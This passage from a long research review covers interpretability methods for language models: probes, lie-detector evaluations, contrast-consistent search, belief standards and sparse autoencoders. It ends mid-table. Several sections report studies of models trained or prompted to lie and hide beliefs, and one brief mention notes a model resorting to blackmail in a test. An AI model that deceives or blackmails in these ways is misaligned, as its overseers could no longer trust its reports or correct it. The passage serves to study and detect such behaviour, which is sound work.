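When the target and nuisance were uncorrelated in training, the average shift among the most accurate extractors fell to 0.08 or less in every setting except the restaurant reviews. In that setting, it still ranged from 0.02 to 0.28 for Qwen, and individual reviews changed more than the average suggests because shifts in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The model's own directions for service and food are close together, so balanced data cannot fully separate them.

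Researchers who can't balance their data can instead choose the extractor that does best on texts where target and nuisance disagree. This lowered Qwen's average sensitivity on restaurant reviews from .69 to .54. When the choice also included extractors from which Klein had removed the nuisance direction, sensitivity fell to .34 and AUROC fell by less than 0.01. But all these remedies require labels for the nuisance, so the researcher has to name it in advance. An extractor that passes Klein's test for food could still be sensitive to the price of the meal.

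### Why deception is so hard to label

Deceptive statements are hard to label because a false statement may be a mistake. A lie is commonly defined as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, and strategic deception also involves trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. To label a model's reply as either, a researcher must already have a view about what the model believes, and for strategic deception also about what it is trying to do. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers therefore lack the clearly labelled examples they need to test a detector.

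Some apparent deception may be a reflex. A stick insect's body misleads predators without the insect trying to make them believe anything, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent thinks. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice could be more like the insect. To find out, researchers would have to vary the information the model has about its audience and see whether it adapts its answers.

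Other cases may be role-play. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark for honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. Under the benchmark's rules, the reply would count as dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, although the question itself may have raised the suspicion.

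A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it kept claiming to be Qwen under most questioning. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, it almost always stopped role-playing when told to. Its claim to be Qwen may therefore have been an honest error.

Observers can infer what an animal believes because they have a fair idea of what it wants and can see what it does. A chatbot's goals are uncertain, and it does almost nothing except produce text. Smith and colleagues suggest that models that act as agents may be easier to study, because their actions can contradict their words.

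### Newer labels for lies

One option is to label lies rather than motives. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses the Liars' Bench dataset. In one part of the dataset, a reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. This rule assumes that the instructions don't change what the model believes. In another part, a reply counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's established description of itself. Gemini's claim to be Qwen shows why that rule is open to doubt.

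von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, settle the question of role-play by stipulation. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as its default assistant, even if it suits the character the model is playing. Their dataset contains 8,916 answers from three models, half given as the ordinary assistant and half as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most earlier probes separated the two halves well in Llama 3.3 70B, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one did not. When the team placed both kinds of answer after the same character prompt, one probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and another from 0.901 to 0.328.

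Like Klein, von Klinski and colleagues then looked for nuisances. In one test, the model is told to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets, and the probe compares a right answer that breaks the formatting rule with a wrong answer that follows it. All but one of the earlier probes ranked the wrong answers higher more often than not, so they seem to have tracked obedience more than truth. A new probe, whose training data include questions with instructions to answer falsely, passed this test and scored 0.976 on the characters. The researchers expect that other nuisances remain. In a newer model, an earlier probe passed all three of their nuisance tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 on the characters. *Interpretability*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists some candidates: it is an open problem whether researchers can separate an intent to deceive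 from the truth of a statement, or a model's own belief from what it thinks the user believes.

Lies told on instruction may also differ from the ones that matter in practice. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed lies with spontaneous ones, which a Llama model told because a scenario gave it an incentive. Probes trained on spontaneous lies identified instructed ones with 98% accuracy, but probes trained on instructed lies identified spontaneous ones with at most 89% accuracy. When the task was to tell inventions, omissions and honest replies apart, probes trained on instructed examples recognised only 16% of the spontaneous inventions. The labels also complicate this comparison, because the instruction determined them for the instructed examples and an AI judge determined them for the spontaneous ones. The judge's ratings matched a person's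 about 82 to 85% of the time.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to verify what models believe. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie or keep secrets, and found little evidence that most of these models believed the opposite of what they said. They then trained 13 models of their own. One was trained to believe that the user is a woman. It states this belief in its private reasoning and uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The translations supply some of the behavioral evidence that Smith and colleagues found missing in ordinary conversation.

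Detectors that had worked on prompted lies did much worse on these models. The median accuracy of a probe built to the Apollo design, averaged over lies and honest replies, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing. Part of the problem was the cut-off score, since the probe's AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, was still 0.75. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in how the original Apollo study set its cut-off. Correcting the error lowered the share of deceptive replies caught from at least 96% to 73%, with false alarms on 1% of honest replies.

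An AI judge that read the models' reasoning did best, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because the team had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this approach is circular, because researchers must already be able to detect a lie in at least one setting to show that the model believes the opposite of what it says. A dataset built this way leaves out any lie that existing methods cannot expose, which is where a new detector would be most useful.

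## Can a concept be specified by its logical role instead of by examples?

To label a lie, a researcher has to know what the model believes, which is often what they are using the probe to find out. They can instead describe how a belief must behave, then search the activations for anything that behaves that way. If a model marks sentences as true or false, it should give opposite marks to "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are not mammals". A researcher can check this without knowing which of the two the model believes.

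### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS). They argued that truth obeys rules of logic that few other features in a language model are likely to obey. The method has five steps:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). Nobody has to know the answer.
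2. Record the model's activation at the last token of each text.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from the activations of all the "Yes" texts, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the search could simply find the most obvious difference within each pair, which is the last word.
4. Fit a linear probe *p* that turns an activation into a probability that the text is true. Choose its weights to make this loss as small as possible, on average, over all pairs:

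   loss = (p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

5. To answer a question, average p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). Answer "yes" if the result is above 0.5.

The first term of the loss measures consistency. It is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe could achieve this by always giving 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence: it is small only if at least one of the probabilities is close to zero. Some invented values show how the terms work together:

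| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.74 |

The probe in the last row does badly because it rates both "yes" and "no" as probably true. The probes in the first two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so the loss can't determine which side of the probe means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the correct answers and kept the better one, though they also describe how compound sentences could identify the right reading without labels.

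Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead a model by first showing it questions with wrong answers. The accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model may have retained knowledge that its false answers didn't reflect, or the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, since examples with correct answers affected the model in much the same way.

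### Other features that obey the rules

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the CCS conditions do not single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, there is a probe that meets the conditions perfectly. The probe gives x⁺ a probability of 1 and x⁻ a probability of 0 if the question has the property, and the reverse if it does not. The two probabilities always sum to one and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible value, although the probe ignores the answer to the question. The proof shows only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to compute a given property, and training may not find a probe that does.

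Experiments showed that contrast-consistent search (CCS) can find features other than the intended one. Farquhar and colleagues applied CCS to film reviews in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, after adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to chance, and many probes perfectly separated the prompts by which word had been added. In another experiment, each prompt stated whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's.

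The task in a third experiment was to name the topic of a text. The prompt did not state Alice's opinion, but it showed her answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but did well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answers.

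This last result is the most troubling for CCS because a character's beliefs can obey logic as well as the model's own, whereas "Banana" is plainly not a belief. Farquhar and colleagues expect models to represent many such viewpoints, because predicting text from the internet requires some grasp of what different political groups or cultures believe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) offers some support. It reports that the direction separating falsehoods people of a given era believed from falsehoods they did not believe is almost at a right angle to the direction for truth. A model may therefore track what a group would endorse separately from what is true. However, Farquhar and colleagues point out that where the prompt stated Alice's opinion, the probe may have detected only whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice, rather than the opinion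 itself.

### How much the logic contributes

Burns and colleagues also tried a method with no consistency condition, which takes the direction along which the differences between "Yes" and "No" activations vary most. It scored 70.1%, almost as much as CCS. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, examined why. On statements about the locations of cities, CCS averaged 99% accuracy in a Llama 2 model. It averaged 98% with the confidence term alone, but only 70% with the consistency term alone. The confidence term favours directions along which activations vary a lot, and in a well-made set of pairs, truth tends to lie along one of these. CCS thus seems to succeed largely because truth is a major source of variation in the data.

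Schouten and Bloem replaced the loss with a calculation that ranks every direction by how strongly the two members of each pair oppose each other along it. On a dataset of questions about likely causes and effects, the top direction tracked whether the suggested answer was pleasant or unpleasant, and the second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy. No single direction stood out in the ranking, which suggested that several features fit the conditions. Someone still has to read examples to work out what such features are.

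More recent methods have the same weakness. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS and several alternatives on Llama 3.1 models. When asked to judge whether political statements were factually correct, almost every method sorted them by political leaning instead. On maths problems, a note that a character agreed with one of the solutions cut most methods' accuracy by over 10 percentage points, while changing the tense of a solution made little difference. Averaging many probes, or adding labels from an easier task, only partly helped. Without labels, someone using these methods would have no direct way to notice the failure.

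A search by role can also miss a concept that isn't prominent enough. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that looks for a set of logically consistent labels that the model can easily predict from one another. The method could not recover a made-up preference for poems that mention the sun, because nothing about the task suggests the sun as a criterion.

### Four standards for a belief

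An obvious reply is that one rule about negation was never enough to define belief, and that researchers should add more conditions. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

| Standard | Requirement | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right on questions that the model should be able to answer | Other properties, such as "true and easy to verify online", match truth on any usable test set |
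| Coherence | It roughly obeys logic and probability, covers compound sentences, and gives the same result when a sentence is reworded | Many other things are coherent, such as what is true in an imagined world |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works across subjects | The direction for truth can differ even between plain and negated statements about cities |
| Use | The model relies on it as one relies on a belief when choosing its output | Testing this requires some idea of what the model is trying to do |

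The standards are meant to work together. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined probes trained only for accuracy, which scored over 80% on a set of common facts. The probes' accuracy dropped to between 40% and 60% when negated sentences were added, so they failed the coherence standard. The accuracy standard rules out the "Banana" feature and an Alice who is wrong about companies. But a representation of what a well-informed expert would say could meet the standards of accuracy, coherence and uniformity, and only the use standard could distinguish it from the model's own belief.

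Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by steering it. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If pushing its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" makes it recommend a newspaper instead, that is evidence that the model uses the representation. Such tests are easier for grammar. If a researcher changes the representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" instead of "are". A belief has no such fixed effect on output, because true beliefs help both an honest model and a deceptive one but lead them to say different things.

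Testing for a model's beliefs therefore depends on assumptions about its aims, and vice versa. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) make a similar point in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, using philosophical theories of mind. They find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but argue that belief and desire also require stable dispositions to act, for which they consider the evidence inconclusive.

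### Recent tests of coherence and use

Researchers have begun to measure how far models meet such conditions. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, took a condition from formal epistemology, the mathematical study of rational belief. It requires a belief to remain probable when one assumes any other statement that one does not reject. They turned this into a score:

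stability of P = share of non-rejected statements *x* for which the probability of P given *x* stays above the threshold for belief

If a model does not reject 200 other statements, and the probability of P stays above the threshold when conditioned on each of 170 of them separately, P's stability is 0.85. A model might rate "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" as equally probable, but if it also rates "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, its belief about Oslo is less stable.

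Dies and colleagues estimated the probabilities in 12 models with probes that read the activations for sentences of the form "Given x, P". The probabilities were rarely exactly coherent, but small adjustments usually made them so, with a median between 0.015 and 0.062 depending on the subject. The researchers also compared beliefs that the probes rated about equally probable, and measured how far each moved when a user repeatedly challenged it. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 83% of model-subject combinations, which gives the score some meaning beyond the probes.

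The near-coherence is weaker evidence that the probes found beliefs. Dies and colleagues trained them on labelled statements, and the labels for the "Given x, P" sentences came from a logical rule for conditionals, so some of the coherence may come from that training. A representation of what most people believe might also meet the coherence conditions. Dies and colleagues used logical conditions to assess a representation they had found with labels, which is more modest than using the conditions to find it.

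*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing how models use beliefs, though it doesn't look at activations. It compares the probabilities that models state with the decisions they make in tasks such as screening for kidney disease and playing Werewolf, a game of hidden identities. Stated probabilities were relatively good measures of the beliefs behind the decisions, especially in more capable models. These tasks have a given aim, so researchers can work out what decision a belief should lead to. That is much harder when they don't know what the model is trying to achieve.

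### Searching for concepts by their shape

The same approach could in principle find concepts other than belief. Soon after the CCS paper appeared, Kaarel Hänni, writing for a research team, proposed searching for concepts by their "shape". The idea resembles *Ramsification*, a way of defining a theory's new terms. Suppose a theory says that electrons have charge, that charged things tickle and that electrons cause lightning. "Electron" and "charge" then mean whatever makes these statements as true as possible. Likewise, a researcher would write down how several concepts are related and look for features in a model that are related in the same way.

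The post sketches conditions for logical inference, probability, the weighing of options in planning, and preferences. For preferences, it borrows from decision theory. A model's *utility* for an outcome, or how much it wants that outcome, should satisfy this equation for gambles:

utility(A with probability *q*, otherwise B) = *q* × utility(A) + (1 − *q*) × utility(B)

If A has a utility of 10 and B a utility of 2, an even chance of either should have a utility of 6. Researchers could search for features that follow this rule without first guessing the model's preferences.

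Many other quantities also satisfy this condition. Suppose A and B are holidays in places that get 10 and 2 millimetres of rain. The expected rainfall for an even chance of either is 6 millimetres, so the search could find a rainfall forecast instead of a desire. Hänni acknowledges that the expected value of any random quantity fits, and suggests prompts or extra training that would make the model's preferences more prominent. But this relies on prominence, as CCS does. Hänni also suspects that some convoluted meaning will fit almost any list of conditions, and hopes that searching only among features the model has learned will exclude most such meanings. The team had not yet run the new experiments when the post appeared.

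Utility differs from rainfall in its effect on choices, since a model should tend to pick the option with the higher utility. Adding this condition requires a theory of how the model's wants and beliefs together produce its actions, and researchers would have to test it in situations where the model has a choice to make.

For other states, even the basic rules are missing. In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) applies Herrmann and Levinstein's standards to representations of emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering along these representations changed how often the model resorted to blackmail, which is good evidence that they affect behaviour. But fear is not true or false, so the accuracy standard has no direct counterpart. Emotions also don't follow logically from one another, so it is unclear what would make them coherent. Values pose a similar problem, because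 someone can value both honesty and kindness without contradiction even when the two require different actions.

Belief has the best-developed theory of all these states, but the beliefs of an imagined character also satisfy its rules. Hänni describes a search that would find a model's beliefs and goals together by using the relations between them, but places it in a "hyperoptimistic limit" where researchers have already solved decision theory.

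## Can a sparse autoencoder supply the categories by itself?

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns to break a model's activations into features without being given a list of concepts to look for. It needs neither the labelled examples used to train a probe nor the theory of the concept required for a search by logical role. If its features were the categories that the model itself uses, researchers would not have to invent any.

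### How the algorithm works

An autoencoder converts its input into another form and then rebuilds the input from it. In an SAE, the input is an activation x. An *encoder* computes a list of numbers z, with one entry for each feature, and a *decoder* uses these entries to add up the features' directions:

z = ReLU(W x + b)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The directions d₁ to d_m, each of length one, form the *dictionary*, and c is a constant that the decoder adds every time. Training adjusts W, b, c and the dictionary to make this loss as small as possible over millions of activations:

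loss = ||x̂ − x||² + λ||z||₁

The first term is the squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the rebuilt activation and the original. The second term penalises the use of many features at once. It is the sum of the entries of z multiplied by λ, a number the researcher chooses. Without this penalty, the problem would have countless solutions, because the dictionary has far more features than an activation has numbers. For example, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 features for activations of 2,304 numbers. In *Position*, a defence of SAEs, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain the penalty by saying that all the text on the internet covers a vast number of concepts, but a single sentence contains only a few.

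A small example shows what the penalty does. The activation is (3, 4), and the dictionary has three directions: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), the cooking direction from the first section. We set c to zero and λ to 0.1.

| Entries z | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Sum of entries | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4, 0) | (0, 4) | 9 | 4 | 9.4 |
| (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 0.7 |
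| (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 4.95) | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 4.95 | 0.4975 |

Two of these decompositions are exact, but the one that uses only the cooking direction has a lower penalty. The last row has the lowest loss, because making the entry slightly too small reduces the penalty more than it increases the error.

A common variant, the TopK SAE, avoids this shrinkage. It drops the penalty, keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. If the encoder projects the activation onto each direction, the entries are 3, 4 and 5. With K = 1, only the 5 remains, and the decoder rebuilds (3, 4) exactly.

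Sparse autoencoders are trained without labels such as "cooking". The result is a numbered list of directions, and a person or, more often, another language model still has to describe each feature from the texts that activate it.

### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

In 2025, two large evaluations of SAEs gave disappointing results, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team made research on them a lower priority.

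Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. For each task, they found the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a probe on those features alone. They then tested whether adding SAE probes would help a practitioner who tries several ordinary probing methods on spare data and uses the best one. The practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on new data would have dropped slightly. SAE probes also did not help on average when examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. They performed worse than an ordinary probe when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, for instance by being in another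 language.

Part of the trouble was that some of the chosen features were irrelevant. In a probe for the phrase "living room", one feature responded to living rooms and another to materials for scientific experiments. The features have readable descriptions, so a language model could rank them by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked feature improved the probe on new kinds of text.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested steering as well as detection. They took 500 concepts from a public list of descriptions of SAE features, so every concept supposedly had a feature of its own. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept. For steering, an AI judge rated from 0 to 2 whether the steered model's reply was fluent, followed the instruction and included the concept. The averages over two Gemma models were:

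| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The two SAE rows differ only in how the researchers picked the feature. Using labelled examples instead of automatic descriptions raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, which suggests that the lower score was due more to the descriptions than to the dictionary. Wu and colleagues note that automatic descriptions tend to focus on particular words and miss more abstract patterns. But even the features picked with labelled examples detected concepts only about as well as a classifier that counts words, and they were no better for steering than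 the features picked by description.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got much better steering from SAEs. They matched features to tags, such as "baseball", that users had put on their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They also required signs that a feature affects the model's output, and kept only the 50 best matches. These features steered a Gemma model nearly as well as fine-tuning did in the original benchmark, though not as well as prompting. The result supports using SAEs to control models, but it depended on categories that people had already supplied.

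Peng and colleagues argue that all these evaluations put SAEs to the wrong use. The researcher names a concept and uses the SAE to detect it or steer towards it, so the concept is an input. Other methods do this well and have an advantage, because an SAE's reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original activation. SAEs do better when the concept is the output, when the researcher has a question and does not know which concept will answer it. That concept may be a familiar one, such as surprise, but a researcher may not know in advance that surprising headlines get more clicks.

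Their main example comes from earlier work by several of the same researchers. They trained an SAE on embeddings of whole texts, selected the features that best predicted how much attention a headline received, and had a language model describe those features. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or direct prompting did, and people rated the hypotheses more helpful. Other researchers used closely related methods to study how a language model adds 36 and 59. They found one feature for adding roughly 40 and roughly 50 and another for the final digit 5, a split that would have been hard to guess. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a similar search for changes in the behaviour of OpenAI's models over time.

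Flawed features can also be useful for discovery. Suppose a feature for surprise responds to only half of all surprising headlines. It would make a poor detector, but it could still lead a researcher to the right hypothesis. The researcher could then label the headlines for surprise and test the hypothesis without the SAE.

The distinction fits the published results well, though far fewer studies have tested SAEs on discovery than on detection. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that better methods may make SAEs competitive on known concepts. Researchers can use an SAE to generate hypotheses about headlines even if the language model doesn't divide up the world the way the SAE's dictionary does, but that difference matters a great deal if they want to learn the model's goals.

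### Evidence that the features are not the model's own

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that a model's own list of features would have to be unique (every good search finds the same list), complete, and atomic (no feature breaks down into others). SAEs have trouble with all three requirements.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether SAEs learn the same features when only their random starting values differ. They trained pairs of SAEs and matched the features of each pair one-to-one to maximize their similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match. Only 30% of features were shared between SAEs with 131,072 features trained on Llama 3 8B, and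 42% between SAEs with 32,768 features trained on a much smaller model. Even across nine training runs on the smaller model, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others.

Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its nearest partner in the other dictionary responded to something unrelated. A researcher who trains only one SAE may therefore miss an interpretable feature by chance. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs trained with the λ penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did.

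To test whether SAE dictionaries were complete, Leask and colleagues moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If a transplanted feature reduced the smaller SAE's error, it carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error grew, the feature duplicated information the smaller SAE already had. Both happened often, because larger dictionaries had some entirely new features and some finer versions of old ones. The second pattern is called *feature splitting*. In one earlier study, a feature for text in base64, a way of writing computer data as characters, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

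Larger dictionaries can also merge concepts. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary could have six features, two of which are active for a blue square. It could instead have nine features, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. The nine-feature dictionary has a lower penalty because fewer features are active at once. The cooking direction in the worked example could also be a merger. If d₁ stood for heat and d₂ for liquids, the loss would still be lower with a single feature for hot liquids.

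Leask and colleagues looked for such mergers by training a second SAE on the dictionary directions of the first. A feature for Einstein split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. Whether Einstein is one concept or several depends on the purpose. The researchers recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

A related problem, *feature absorption*, makes general features unreliable. A dictionary may contain a feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". On "lion", the specific feature can activate instead of the general one, even though the word starts with L. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) reports this in SAEs for image models too, along with a milder form in which the general feature weakens as the specific one gets stronger.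 A feature for deception could similarly fail to activate on the kinds of deception that have their own features.

Korznikov and colleagues showed that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well without finding most of the directions that make them up. They generated artificial activations, each consisting of 100 numbers, by adding together about 20 directions at a time from a known set of 3,200. Some directions occurred often and many very rarely, as concepts do in real text. They tested four types of SAE, all with the correct dictionary size and number of active features. Each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, the TopK SAE found 99.9% of them, while the other three found almost none.

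They also trained SAEs on real activations while holding some of the weights at or near random values. In one version, each dictionary direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting point. If the usual tests measured how well an SAE had learned a model's features, these handicapped versions should have done far worse:

| Test | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
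| Share of variation rebuilt | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of feature descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing what the model states | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The table is stronger evidence against the tests than against SAEs. The handicapped versions could still learn a lot because their remaining weights could adapt, and 37 degrees allows a lot of movement in a space with thousands of dimensions. But researchers can no longer treat readable descriptions and good reconstruction as proof that a dictionary matches the model. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found further faults in a widely used set of SAE tests. In two of the tests, scores fell during training under some settings, as if an untrained SAE were better. Most of the other tests could not reliably distinguish between similar SAEs.

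### Evidence that something stable lies underneath

The disagreement between training runs may be less serious than the 30% figure makes it look. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, an early language model, and measured how often each feature reappeared. Features reappeared about 75% of the time on average, but most reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The dictionaries were smaller than Paulo and Belrose's, which probably explains some of the difference.

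Deleting the stable features from the reconstruction harmed GPT-2's predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. The unstable features also tended to concern the surface of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

Together, the unstable features occupied a region of activation space that was much the same in every run and had fewer effective dimensions than the region occupied by the stable ones. Two dictionaries can cover the same region with different directions. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) span a plane, and so do (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). If nothing in the data favours one pair, the random starting values decide which pair the SAE learns. In that case, the individual features depend partly on how the SAE was trained,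 even though the region they span is a property of the model.

Some of the disagreement comes from the encoder, which has to produce all the entries in a single step and often doesn't find the best ones for the dictionary. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaced the encoder with a procedure that solves for the best entries separately for each activation. On artificial data, this method recovered the true directions almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including some where ordinary SAEs failed. On real models, dictionaries from different runs were 17.6% more consistent than the average for six types of SAE. In the artificial data, consistency between runs had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true directions. That makes consistency a useful sign of recovery, but the artificial activations were built as sums of directions, and real ones may not have that structure.

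Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from that assumption and work out what follows. They suppose that a model's representation of any text x has the form

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

where no more than K of the M entries are above zero for any one text. They call these M features *atoms*. They add two conditions. The directions must be distinct enough that two different sparse combinations never give the same activation. And every set of K atoms must occur together somewhere, in sufficiently varied strengths.

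Under these conditions, they prove that no other dictionary of the same size can rebuild every activation exactly with K features per text. No dictionary of any size can do it with fewer than K, and a smaller dictionary would need at least 2K features for some texts. This would rule out merged features such as the blue square. A merged feature fixes the proportions of its parts, so the cooking direction rebuilds (3, 4) exactly but leaves a squared error of 1.96 on (4, 3). No single feature can stand for both heat and liquids if they occur in all proportions.

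But the second condition is hard to meet. In the example of colours and shapes, some combinations never occur, because no object is both red and blue all over. One concept can also imply another. For example, any text about Alcatraz is also about San Francisco. For such cases, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove a weaker result about when the features are active, which does not determine their exact directions.

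Real SAEs are also too small and only approximate. A second theorem, the *recovery principle*, covers a dictionary with m features, fewer than the number of atoms. It guarantees that the dictionary closely matches atom *i* if

share of texts containing atom *i* ≥ C × (sum of the shares of all atoms rarer than the *m*th most common)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m. If C were 2 and the shares of the rarer atoms added up to 0.01, the dictionary would capture every atom that occurs in at least 2% of texts. A larger dictionary leaves less in the tail, so the guarantee extends to rarer atoms. The theorem assumes that training comes close to the best possible loss and allows the right number of active features.

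If this is correct, most features of a small dictionary should reappear in larger ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, 73% of the features for one model and 69% for the other had a close match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. Principal components, a standard way of finding the main directions in data, overlapped by at most 15% across collections, and usually by close to zero.

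The theory could also explain feature splitting. Suppose the atoms are "pet", "dog" and "cat". A dictionary with room for one feature learns a blend that is active for all pets. With room for two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and the general feature disappears. With room for all three, the general feature should return. Something similar happened with words that begin with "a". The best-matching feature was active for 88% of words beginning with "ap" in a dictionary of 512 features, 34% in one of 2,048 and 93% in one of 131,072. The dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as many features per text as the largest, so the main cause may have been too strict a limit on active features.

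### What the two sides measure

The headline figures look contradictory, but they answer different questions:

| Study | Comparison | Activations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Two dictionaries of equal size, different starting values | Llama 3 8B | 30% of 131,072 features shared |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 96 dictionaries of equal size, different starting values | GPT-2 | 16,384 features, reappearing 75% of the time on average |
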